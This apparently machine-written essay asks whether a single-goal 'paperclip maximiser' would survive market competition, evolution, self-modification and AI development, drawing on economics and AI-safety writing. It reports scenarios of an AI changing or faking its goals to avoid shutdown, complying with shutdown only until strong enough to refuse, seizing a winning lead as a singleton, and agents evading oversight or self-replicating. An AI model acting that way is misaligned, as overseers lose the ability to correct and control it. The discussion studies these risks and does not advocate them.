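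Some economists have argued that reckless traders could survive as a group even though nearly all of them fail, because the few lucky ones would become so rich. Blume and Easley reply that, with any fixed number of traders, even the lucky ones eventually fail. If a thousand paperclip maximisers each bet everything on every toss of their own coin, with a 60% chance of winning each time, about six would have anything left after ten tosses and probably none after twenty. A population of organisms avoids this because the lucky ones leave several offspring, each of which then faces its own risks.

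### Markets with missing bets

Accurate agents profit from other agents' mistakes only if they can bet against them. In an example from Blume and Easley's survey, two traders with equal wealth can save only by buying one asset. The asset doubles in value each period, but one trader, an optimist, believes it triples. Given their preferences, the accurate trader saves a quarter of its wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. Because the optimist saves more, the accurate trader has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth after ten periods. If the traders could also buy claims on the asset's return, the accurate one could take the optimist's money by betting that the asset would only double.

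In this example, the effect of the optimist's mistake depends on what the agent values. Traders with logarithmic satisfaction would save the same share whatever return they expected, so the optimist would gain nothing from its mistake. At the other extreme, a paperclip maximiser that values every clip equally could switch from producing to saving if it slightly overestimated how fast its factories grow.

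Pessimists can survive as well. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, proved that a trader who is both more impatient and less accurate than her rival can last indefinitely and influence prices. Suppose the only thing on sale is a bond that pays one unit next year. A patient trader with a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady income values it at 0.99. An impatient trader has a discount factor of 0.9, but she wrongly believes she has a one-in-ten chance of having half as much to consume next year. With logarithmic utility, a unit would be worth twice as much to her in that case, so she values the bond at 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2), which is also 0.99. The two have no reason to trade, and both keep what they have.

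If she lost her fear, she would value the bond at only 0.9 and start borrowing from the patient trader. In a complete market she would lose money even while afraid, because the patient trader could sell her insurance against the bad year and keep the premium whenever that year did not come.

Firms often can't insure against their losses either. Blume and Easley describe a result by Dutta and Radner that a firm maximising its expected discounted dividends will almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting for ever. The dividend maximiser pays out everything above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A paperclip maximiser that turned all its spare steel into clips would run the same risk, even if its estimates of the danger were perfect.

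### Newcomers, heirs and thieves

The most patient agent takes longer to get ahead, or never owns everything, if new agents keep arriving. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, studied an economy in which newcomers live for ever but start with nothing. In the long run, either the most patient agents own all the capital or less patient agents own some too. Since newcomers bring no capital, capital per head can stay constant only if existing owners keep adding to theirs, which they do only when the interest rate is above their discount rate. If the interest rate is also above the discount rate of the next most patient agents, they save too. Bouché and Pakhnin found that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can lead less patient agents to own capital in an economy where the most patient would otherwise own it all.

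Death has a similar effect if patience doesn't pass to the heirs. In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) let some agents die each period and leave their wealth to descendants with randomly chosen discount rates. More patient agents are still richer on average, but no line of heirs stays patient long enough to own everything. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs and spend all their savings before they die, and found that people with many different discount rates would then own capital. A machine that lasts for centuries with the same goal is much closer to Ramsey's immortal families than any human owner is.

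Rivals may also want wealth for its own sake. The economics article *Time Preference And The Distributions Of Wealth And Income* includes such consumers in its model. According to its abstract, their taste for wealth keeps the most patient consumers from ending up with all of it.

All these models assume that agents keep what they own unless they choose to spend or sell it. In Ramsey's model, the impatient families live at subsistence while their neighbours own all the capital, and they never try to seize any of it. If they could, the patient families would also need some way to defend it. The economist Thomas Norman points out that Blume and Easley's theorem also assumes that the agents' decisions don't affect the course of the economy. This is reasonable for a small investor, but not for a machine that is turning much of the world's steel into paperclips.

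### Why births and consumption have different discount rates

These results seem to contradict the biological models, in which a lineage does best by discounting births at the rate of population growth plus mortality, which might be 3 per cent a year. In the market models, an agent that discounts consumption at 3 per cent loses to one that discounts it at 1 per cent. Blume and Easley call their models "distinctly not biological", because nothing in them corresponds to a gene.

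The contradiction disappears because a birth adds to a lineage's stock, whereas consumption reduces an agent's wealth. A birth is an investment for the lineage because the child can have children of its own, and delaying the birth loses the growth it would have produced. An investor whose capital earns 3 per cent a year likewise discounts future income at 3 per cent, even if it has no pure time preference.

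Consumption in the market corresponds to anything an organism does that doesn't help it survive or reproduce. The early breeders that put a tenth of their resources into paperclips fell behind for the same reason that an investor does when it consumes a larger share of its wealth than its rivals. Selection therefore favours discounting births at the rate that makes the lineage grow fastest and discounting consumption as little as possible.

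In one respect, a paperclip maximiser would do worse in the biological models, where mutation keeps producing new types. In Blume and Easley's market the set of agents is fixed, so the most patient agent can spend 1 per cent of its wealth on clips every year and still win, provided that no rival spends less. If new types kept appearing in the market too, one that spent 0.9 per cent would eventually overtake it, and would then be overtaken by one that spent even less.

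A patient lineage may also grow in number. Stefanski and Trew (2019) cite evidence that patience tends to run in families and that more patient people have more children. They argue that populations have therefore grown more patient over time, and that this helps explain why real interest rates have fallen over millennia. Dividing a fortune among many children doesn't reduce the lineage's share of total wealth, as long as each child saves the same proportion as their parents.

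## Whether a single goal would survive competition, copying and self-modification

In the models of breeding and of markets, an agent that spends resources on paperclips falls behind a rival that spends them on growth. Tyler thought that caring about anything except one's own heritable information is itself a weakness. If he is right, even a very patient paperclip maximiser would eventually lose to rivals that want only to multiply.

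### The handicap argument

Tyler argues in *Handicapped Superintelligence* that almost any departure from the goal that nature gives organisms is likely to be a competitive weakness. In a forum discussion, he called paperclip maximisers handicapped and described a healthy superintelligence as one that values only its genes, meaning small chunks of heritable information of any kind.

His main example is a machine built to serve humans. Humans travel badly through space, so the machine would tend to stay on the home planet with them, where a large meteorite could hit them all. Rivals could also exploit its attachment to humans, as the villain Zod does in the film *Superman II* when he notices that Superman cares about humans and attacks him through them.

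These are separate disadvantages. Staying at home uses time and resources that a rival would put into growth. Zod's attack works even if Superman devotes no resources to humans, because it depends only on what he would give up to save them. A paperclip maximiser has the same weakness. Suppose it owns a warehouse of 10 million clips and a factory that will make another 8 million. If a rival credibly threatens to melt the clips unless it gets the factory, the maximiser hands the factory over. A pure replicator, which wants only to multiply, would let the clips melt. A rival can threaten a replicator's copies too, but giving up resources to save them protects the replicator's fitness, whereas the maximiser gives up fitness to save clips.

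Tyler concedes that a single agent in charge of everything could hold an arbitrary goal and keep it reasonably stable, and that an encounter with aliens is unlikely any time soon. The handicap matters when such an agent meets a rival from outside. One critic thought it odd to prepare for hostile aliens by building a machine that doesn't care about humans either. Tyler answered that he didn't want machines to be indifferent to humans, and that he expected most builders to make them obey the law. Their exchange was about what people should build and didn't settle which kind of agent would win.

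### The patient agent's reply

The main reply to Tyler is that an agent can gather resources first and use them for its goal later. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, points out that anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off predators, whatever they want the resources for. If he wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of itself, he will expand too, so that the rival doesn't expand unchecked, and make people happy later. As long as agents with different values behave alike in this way, selection favours patience over any particular value.

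Christiano admits that this isn't what we see in nature. He explains that animals don't plan backwards from distant results, so evolution could make them multiply only by giving them drives, such as hunger, that have this effect without long-term planning. A machine that can plan for the distant future wouldn't need such drives.

Carl Shulman estimated how little it might slow a civilisation to carry a goal through a long race. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to create rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Both send out self-replicating probes, which need huge stores of astronomical and technical data to find their way and build more probes. An instruction to start creating happy lives once the race is over might add one part in a billion to this data and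 slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is far less than the random variation in the distances between stars. The figures are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if the slowdown were many thousands of times greater.

The length of the race matters as much as the size of the penalty. If carrying a goal lowers an agent's growth rate by ε a year, then after t years the agent has

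e^(−εt)

times as much as a rival that started level with it and has no such goal. With a penalty of one in a million, it is 99 per cent as large as the rival after 10,000 years, 37 per cent after a million, and practically nothing after 20 million. Shulman therefore relies on the race being finite. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, so only those within a few billion light-years are within reach. In an endless universe, he concedes, any speed penalty at all would be too much.

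The economist Robin Hanson agreed that a patient civilisation could keep its share in this way, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

An agent can also copy useful habits without acquiring the motives behind them. In a LessWrong discussion of *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, one commenter argued that an AI with enough strategic skill doesn't need curiosity, play or anger, because it can work out when behaving that way would be useful. If so, even an environment that rewards curious or friendly conduct wouldn't necessarily turn a paperclip maximiser into a curious or friendly agent. The talk itself discusses a related fear, raised by the blogger Scott Alexander, that competition could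 become so severe that it leaves nothing to spare for anyone's values. AI systems might reach that point quickly because they can replicate so fast.

### Where the reply fails

If competition never ends, the patient agent survives but never makes any clips, like the maximiser that builds factories for ever. If it starts making clips while replicators still exist, it stops growing while they continue to grow, and a rival can seize its clips for their metal. Hanson applies this to people in *On Evolved Values*. He writes that they are free to spend what they have on what they value now, but that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour.

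The agent can still use resources for its goal once they no longer affect the contest. Near the end of Shulman's race, it can turn a star system too far behind the frontier to send out useful probes into paperclips without falling behind in the race. But it must be able to defend the system. One of Shulman's readers pointed out that if attackers are strong enough, an owner has to put everything into defence to survive, leaving nothing for the goal.

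An agent that values the people alive now, or a particular forest, has to protect them for as long as it competes with other agents. A paperclip maximiser loses little by letting today's clips rust, since it can make more later. How far protection sets an agent back depends on whether it gives up resources once or continually. Suppose all the rivals grow at 10 per cent a year, and one of them sets aside 1 per cent of its resources as a nature reserve. It falls about five weeks behind but no further, because the rest of its resources grow as fast as anyone's. If it instead gives up a tenth of its growth every year to look after the reserve, it grows at 9 per cent and after 500 years has about 1 per cent as much as its rivals. Even a reserve that takes few resources gives rivals something to threaten, so the exploitation that Tyler feared may set such an agent back more than the upkeep does.

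The reply also fails if the agent has a high discount rate. Under the waiting rule, an agent whose discount rate is above the growth rate of its factories converts them at once and stops competing. An agent with no pure time preference can do the same if its factories are in great danger, whereas a replicator facing the same danger gains nothing by converting its factories.

One reader of Christiano's post suggested that the kind of machine humans can build in time may be too inefficient to compete with other designs if it has to keep its values stable and plan far ahead, although it might survive as a singleton. Christiano replied that a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory, for instance by killing everyone else. Neither could say how much less efficient a stable goal would make a machine.

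### Keeping a goal while concepts change

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but denies that one would be likely to emerge from realistic training, self-modification and competition. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who held that self-preservation, the pursuit of greater intelligence and other drives usually regarded as means become ends through selection.

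The essay's main argument is that a simple goal takes more computation to maintain as the agent learns. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept for a piece of bent wire. As the agent's understanding of physics improves, it has to keep translating between that concept and what it now believes the world is made of. It must also keep treating clips as its final goal after discovering that it acquired the goal by accident, and reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. The essay concludes that, in a closely matched competition, this extra computation may make the agent lose to rivals that want power or intelligence for its own sake and have no such translation to do.

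Translating a goal into new concepts probably wouldn't take much of an agent's resources. An agent that is still building factories doesn't need an exact definition of a paperclip, because more factories are better under any definition. It can store the old definition and work out the details when it starts production. It also needs to translate the goal only once for each change of concepts, however big it is, so the translation takes a smaller share of its resources as it grows. Its rivals face similar problems. "Intelligence" is no easier to define in terms of fundamental physics than "paperclip", and a replicator that keeps redesigning itself must decide what still counts as a copy.

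By the essay's own account, its view would be weaker if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts, or if self-modifying systems protected arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general interest in keeping their options open. It would also be weaker if agents with rigid, narrow targets routinely beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments, if reflection didn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or machines, or if a singleton locked in a simple goal before selection could act. Researchers can look for some of these results in existing systems, but they wouldn't want to create a singleton to test the last one.

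One commenter offered ants as a counterexample. Ants are very successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings, though they evolve slowly. Small software agents could reproduce using almost no resources and copy useful mechanisms from one another far more reliably than DNA allows. Huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might then beat very intelligent ones. The essayist replied that ants aren't competing with humans to rule the universe, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

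The reply may be correct about a deliberate war between the two, but ants have survived without winning one. Their survival is evidence against the claim that selection always leads towards greater intelligence. It does little to show that a paperclip maximiser would survive, because a swarm of replicators that need few resources to copy themselves is the kind of rival Tyler had in mind.

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher whose work the essay uses in support, holds a weaker view called the obliqueness thesis. Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality is the claim that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. Taylor rejects both this and the opposite extreme, which she calls diagonality, the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that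 improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed, and that some of what we call values will shift as an agent learns, without all agents ending up with the same values.

One of her arguments is that an agent must express its goal in terms of the things it believes exist. The concept of a paperclip fits most naturally into a roughly human picture of the world and becomes awkward in a much more advanced one. She knows of no satisfactory way to carry an old goal into a new picture, and says she would change her mind about this argument if someone found one.

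Another argument is that the same choices can come from different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose plan A makes 100 clips if some ore is pure, and plan B makes 60 if the ore is impure. An agent that thinks both equally likely and values all clips alike scores the plans at 50 and 30. A second agent gives pure ore only a one-in-four chance, but values a clip at 2 if the ore is pure and at two-thirds if it isn't. Its scores are also 50 and 30, so it makes the same choice. Taylor reasons that if the line between beliefs and values is partly arbitrary, and beliefs change with intelligence, values probably change too. She doesn't consider this her strongest argument, and it is weaker still for a machine whose designers have stored the goal in a separate file and can read it.

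If Taylor is right, a paperclip maximiser that became far more intelligent might end up with a goal its makers would no longer recognise. But this gives no reason to expect the new goal to be growth, because the agent could drift from paperclips to something equally useless for reproduction.

### Copying errors and goal protection

A goal can also change because a copy is faulty. If each copying has a one-in-10,000 chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that it is still intact after n successive copyings is

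(1 − 1/10,000)^n ≈ e^(−n/10,000)

which is about 37 per cent after 10,000 copyings and 1 in 22,000 after 100,000.

Selection removes errors that hurt growth, such as a fault in the machinery that builds new probes. But if a patient agent behaves just like a replicator until the race is over, a copy with a corrupted goal will often do as well as an intact one, so selection will not remove it. The better the reply to Tyler works, the less selection does to keep the goal intact, and the agent has to check its copies for corrupted goals itself.

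Software can check for copying errors with little computation. An agent can keep three copies of its goal, copy each separately, and restore any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the probability that at least two go wrong at the same step, and the goal is lost, is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million. With five copies, at least three would have to go wrong at the same step.

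| Copies of the goal | Chance of losing it per copying | Chance that it survives 10,000 copyings | Copyings until survival falls to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 3 in 100 million | 99.97% | 33 million |
| 5 | 1 in 100 billion | 99.99999% | 100 billion |

Shulman relied on this when he argued that computers can resist mutation far better than animals can. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A virus that attacks all the copies in the same way, or a fault in the program that compares them, could defeat any number of copies.

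Redesign threatens a goal more than copying does. When a new model represents the world differently, somebody has to translate the goal for it, and the result can't be checked bit by bit against the old file. If each redesign has a 1 per cent chance of getting the translation wrong, the goal has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 redesigns. Christiano describes a human version of this problem, in which a foundation can expand only by hiring staff who bring their own values, so its aims slowly drift back towards those of the people it can recruit. Parents likewise can't give their children an exact copy of their own values.

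Even rare errors become dangerous once the patient agents start making clips. Suppose one machine in 33 million has the goal of multiplying instead of making clips. During the race it behaves like the rest. When the others stop growing, it continues, and at 10 per cent a year its descendants match the original population in about 170 years, if they can find or seize enough material. The clip-makers therefore have to keep policing one another after the race ends.

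An agent has a reason to put resources into all this protection. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent would adopt certain instrumental goals, such as survival and self-improvement, almost regardless of its final goal. He included keeping the final goal intact among them, as did Bostrom. Omohundro allowed exceptions, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) starts from these. An agent may change its utility function because it prefers the function to have a certain form, or because it needs the memory the function takes up. For instance, an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false could delete the irrelevant half after finding a proof. Miller and colleagues are most interested in the exception where an agent changes its goal to influence others.

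### Changing the goal to make a deal

Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that has reached roughly human intelligence. Its programmers are afraid that it will turn them into paperclips, and ask what it can do to reassure them. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but they would probably realise that it would have no reason to keep the promise once they could no longer switch it off. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes.

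Changing its goal can help a machine achieve the old one. Suppose the machine will make a million clips if it stays on, but with its goal unchanged there is a 90 per cent chance that the programmers will switch it off. Its expected output is then 100,000 clips. If it changes its goal, stays on for certain and spends half its resources on clips, it makes 500,000. Pretending to change would produce even more if it worked, but in this example it would have to work more than half the time to be the better choice.

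Three conditions usually have to hold before an agent would change its own utility function. It must expect the change to serve its present goal better. The way others treat it must matter, so a machine that quickly becomes all-powerful would have no reason to change. And others must be able to see at least part of its utility function, because a secret change would not reassure them.

The same method offers a defence against the exploitation Tyler feared. The maximiser with the warehouse could publicly give itself an intense dislike of paying ransoms. Its rivals would then gain nothing by threatening to melt its clips. Miller and colleagues admit that this is hard to get right, because there is no clear line between blackmail and ordinary bargaining. A barista, for example, also withholds a coffee until the customer pays.

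If an agent that wants only paperclips expects to meet hostile agents, it can visibly rewrite itself to suffer great harm from green paperclips. Its enemies will then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips of any colour.

One change of goal can lead to another. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each gives half its weight to the other's goal. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make together outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. After agreeing to both changes, the former paperclip maximiser wants to rid the world of paperclips.

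The agent could have prevented this with a clause forbidding any later change that was worse by its original goal. But such a clause makes it a less trustworthy ally. The thumbtack maximiser wants assurance that its partner will keep valuing thumbtacks, and a partner that still judges changes by its old goal might find a reason to stop. For similar reasons, allies would look for hidden programs that could switch the agent back to its original goal, and the agent would search for any that its earlier self had planted.

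Miller and colleagues think an agent under severe competition might give up almost all of its original goal. They suppose that many agents with the same technology compete for the resources they need to live, that a slight disadvantage is fatal, and that the agents don't coordinate to limit the competition. Each agent gives a share p of its utility function to being a good partner and an effective opponent, and the rest to everything else it wants. If a higher p always brings in more resources, an agent with a p of 51 per cent drives out one with 50 per cent, and so on until p is close to 1. Tyler describes the same outcome, but these agents reach it by editing their goals instead of dying out.

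The result depends on partners always preferring a higher p. If they are satisfied once an agent is trustworthy enough, raising p beyond that point brings no advantage. The agents might also agree on a maximum, although each would be tempted to cheat. There may also be no single best utility function, since aggressive agents do well among passive ones but badly among their own kind, and a mixture can persist. Miller and colleagues expect a former paperclip maximiser to keep some weight on clips, because it would probably have protected itself with a clause of the kind described above. In their story, it ends up spending a small percentage of its resources on clips, but that share could have supported trillions of human lives. When agents adopt parts of one another's goals, some of the others come to want clips too.

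An agent that can make binding contracts has less need to edit its goal. If a third party can hold its factories as security and hand them over when it breaks a promise, its partners can trust it whatever its goal. In repeated dealings, its reputation can also give them a reason to trust it. But Miller and colleagues point out that an agent able to rewrite itself can repair a ruined reputation by making itself honest, so the threat of losing its reputation deters it less.

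### Winning once

A singleton has no rivals, so it faces no selection from competition. An agent with rivals can also win if its lead is large enough, because the handicap of pursuing its goal takes time to erode that lead. Suppose making paperclips slows a maximiser's growth by a tenth, so that it doubles in size nine times while a rival doubles ten times. If the maximiser starts ten doublings ahead, which makes it about a thousand times as large, the rival catches up only after doubling 100 times. That is growth by a factor of about 10³⁰, so even a rival that started with one gram of equipment would need more matter than the Earth contains. Unless the race continues across many star systems, the available material would run out before the rival caught up.

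Whether such a lead is likely depends on how fast the agents grow. If their resources double every seven years, a one-month head start makes the leader about 1 per cent larger. If they double every week, it makes the leader about 20 times as large. In the forum discussion, Tyler accepted that the first machine of this kind might effectively take over the world, because information technology is often a winner-takes-all market. But he also pointed out that Google wasn't the first search engine and Microsoft wasn't the first maker of operating systems. Later entrants can overtake the first, and in the meantime selection eliminates some kinds of failure.

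*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats the singleton as the strongest objection to its view. It answers that ruling everything is a hard intellectual task that never ends. The singleton has to repair itself, police its descendants, watch for anything new and prepare for threats it can't fully model, so it remains under pressure to become more intelligent. The essay also calls it strange that an agent could be reflective enough to conquer the world yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training.

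But a singleton could notice this and not care, because it would judge a change by its current goal, and the change would still mean fewer clips. Ruling also takes resources away from making clips, but no competitor gains from that. In a race, a 1 per cent disadvantage compounds until the agent has almost nothing, whereas a singleton that uses 1 per cent of its resources on security makes 1 per cent fewer clips. The main danger is a failure of that security, which could let in rogue machines like those Arun imagined or a copy with a corrupted goal. A singleton also remains exposed to Tyler's aliens.

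### The race to colonise

Light takes years to travel between stars, so a founder has little control over distant colonies. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, concludes that after a long period of expansion, what the founders wanted hardly affects how colonists at the frontier behave. He assumes that colonists launch "seeds" towards oases, such as stars, and that whoever reaches an oasis first owns it. His conclusion also requires that colonists' values vary or can change, and that colonies are free to act on them.

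Under these conditions, the descendants of the fastest colonists occupy the leading edge. "Fastest" here means the average speed over a whole cycle of landing, growing and flying on. A colony can speed up the cycle by launching its seeds sooner, making them fly faster or sending them further, but each of these choices means that fewer seeds are launched or fewer survive. Let G be the average number of seeds per colony that reach and settle the next oasis. If G is above 1, some colonists can give up part of their increase in numbers for speed and pull ahead of everyone else. If it is below 1, the line dies out. The frontier therefore belongs to colonists who travel as fast as they can while keeping

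G = (seeds launched) / (seeds needed for one to survive) = 1

If an oasis launches a million seeds, only one succeeds on average. Hanson finds that tougher seeds have a large advantage. If the risk of destruction per light-year is constant, a trillion plain seeds do as well as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far.

A colony at the frontier that spent a tenth of its resources on paperclips would have fewer seeds to launch. To keep G at 1, it would have to send them more slowly or less far, and it would fall behind. As Shulman said, it could avoid this by spending nothing on clips until later. Hanson notes that most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, so a patient maximiser could have most of the universe to work with. In his model, though, few colonists stay that far back, and those who do are in a great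 hurry to catch up. They might also do research and send the results forward to help the frontier, as one of Shulman's readers expected. Colonies that still wanted clips would stop these efforts once they no longer made a difference, but colonies that had come to value the race itself would continue indefinitely.

*Space races*, a paper on how quickly a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists make short journeys and so go through many generations, which gives selection time to act. If seeds can travel straight to distant galaxies, there are few generations. Crossing 10 billion light-years takes a billion generations with journeys of 10 light-years, but only ten with journeys of a billion light-years. After ten generations, a type that leaves 1 per cent fewer colonies in each generation still has about 90 per cent as many as its rivals. Fewer generations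 also mean fewer copying errors and redesigns.

Coordination could prevent the race. Hanson (2008) writes that the mix of "personalities" among future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete, which is why biologists can predict so much from selection. If one authority sets the rules before the first seeds leave, and can build seeds that follow those rules, its goal may spread with the seeds, even if that goal is making paperclips. An authority formed after many independent groups have launched seeds could not call them back.

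## Whether selection and training produce single-goal agents: arguments and experiments

Hanson's colonists compete for stars, whereas today's AI systems compete to be the ones that people build, buy and copy. If machines spread by their own efforts, making paperclips holds them back, as Tyler said. But if people decide which machines to copy, a design may spread because it makes more paperclips. Researchers disagree about which of these processes AI development resembles, and about whether either would give a machine a goal of its own.

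### Natural selection or breeding

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will tend to make the most influential AI systems selfish. By this he means that they will spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since firms build different ones, base new ones on old ones and imitate those that do well.

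In his scenario, firms give AI agents goals such as planning a marketing campaign, along with constraints. One firm tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second firm's agents have more options, so they tend to earn more, and rivals copy them. Firms gradually stop checking what the agents do because checking is slow. Eventually the agents help design their successors, and a new generation may take minutes instead of decades.

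In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or refusing to breed from them. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers also change their designs in large, planned steps and borrow ideas from competitors, so AI systems don't have the separate lines of descent and small random variations found in typical natural selection.

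Lewontin's conditions for natural selection can hold whether law-breaking agents spread or decline, and a simple model shows that the outcome can depend on how many of them inspectors remove. Suppose agents that break the law when they can get away with it earn 10 per cent more than law-abiding ones, and firms copy agents in proportion to their earnings. If the law-breakers start at 1 per cent of the total, they outnumber the others after 49 rounds of copying. But their share shrinks if inspectors find and remove more than about 9 per cent of them in every round.

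Boudry and Friederich think that people can select for safety even in a competitive market. Airlines have become safer while competing for passengers, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards, and accidents are expensive for the airline. Nuclear power has also become safer. They concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and that its developers understand its workings less well. Breeders before modern genetics also had a poor understanding of what they were breeding, and some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. Selection by people doesn't guarantee a safe result either, since an army could select machines for being lethal.

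The comparison with aviation works best for failures that people notice. Plane crashes are widely reported, but an agent that breaks the law only when nobody will find out is much harder to select against. Boudry and Friederich discuss a machine that hides its selfishness from its breeders, and reply that it would have to be selfish already to do this. This is a fair objection to using deception to explain where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't show that breeders would remove selfishness that arose another way, such as by accident during training.

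### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites, although nobody had selected for either.

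They argue that some current methods are becoming more like an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to rewrite one of them, and tests the new version. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still choose the tests. An agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores on SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of programming tasks. None of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

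They also object that farm animals don't get better at outwitting farmers. People breed cows for milk and maize for large cobs, but they select AI for cognitive ability, which is what gives humans their control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, however good it becomes. An agent that writes software and uses the internet can find ways round its restrictions with the same skills that make it useful, so chess is weak evidence about such agents.

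Many people also select AI systems, and they want different things from them. A developer may favour docile models, while a social media platform favours ones that hold people's attention and criminals favour ones that evade filters. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred crops and dogs without any central plan, and who produced many breeds because they wanted different things. Having many selectors makes it less likely that every system ends up with the same goal, but more likely that somebody breeds a machine for one narrow purpose.

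In their letter *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. If people then used it a billion times, it would fail about 100,000 times. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that this behaviour didn't evolve, but say it makes an ecosystem possible.

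Both sides think that self-replicating machines in the wild would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues warn that attempts to destroy them would select for those hardest to destroy, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. One of his readers added that feral dogs still wag their tails and would rather lick people than bite them, because people bred their ancestors. Escaped AI systems might likewise keep some of their original docility, though perhaps not for long if their generations last minutes.

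*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) accepts the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but says that regulators can't use it until somebody defines measurable limits. In the model of law-breaking agents, the relevant measurements would be the advantage of breaking the law and the share of law-breakers that inspectors catch.

Neither scenario leads naturally to a paperclip maximiser. In an ecosystem, a machine that spends steel on clips has less left for copying itself. If breeders selected machines for making clips, each clip would improve a machine's chances of being copied. But the breeders would keep the machine only while they wanted clips, and would probably reject it if it wouldn't stop. They might still breed a patient paperclip maximiser by mistake, because it would have good reason to stop when asked until it was strong enough to refuse.

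### What selection acts on

AI researchers also use the word "selection" for different processes. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the training of a single model as the development of an individual. Selection in the evolutionary sense happens among finished models, which firms copy, modify, use to train successors, or abandon. Training adjusts the numerical parameters of one model, and most of the intermediate versions never compete with anything.

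Models can also pass on what they have learned, which animals can't do through their genes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution. It distinguishes this from Darwinian selection among existing variants and from agent-directed evolution, in which the AI system decides where to look for improvements. A paperclip maximiser that directed its own evolution would keep the changes that led to more clips. But it would already need to have that goal, so agent-directed evolution can't explain where the goal came from.

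Selection among finished agents can be imprecise. *DarwinX* (2026), which describes a method for evolving the software that surrounds a language model, notes that an agent's score can change when researchers rerun it on the same tasks. Suppose one design succeeds at 52 per cent of tasks and another at 50 per cent. If researchers give each of them 100 tasks, the worse design gets the higher score more than a third of the time. A goal that only slightly affects an agent's score may therefore persist for a long time.

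### Why a reward need not become a goal

A developer who selects strictly for one result may not get an agent whose goal is that result. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a score, called a reward. A training rule then adjusts the program's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely.

Suppose a machine can either bend wire into clips or sort it. A single parameter θ gives the probability that it bends the wire:

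p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

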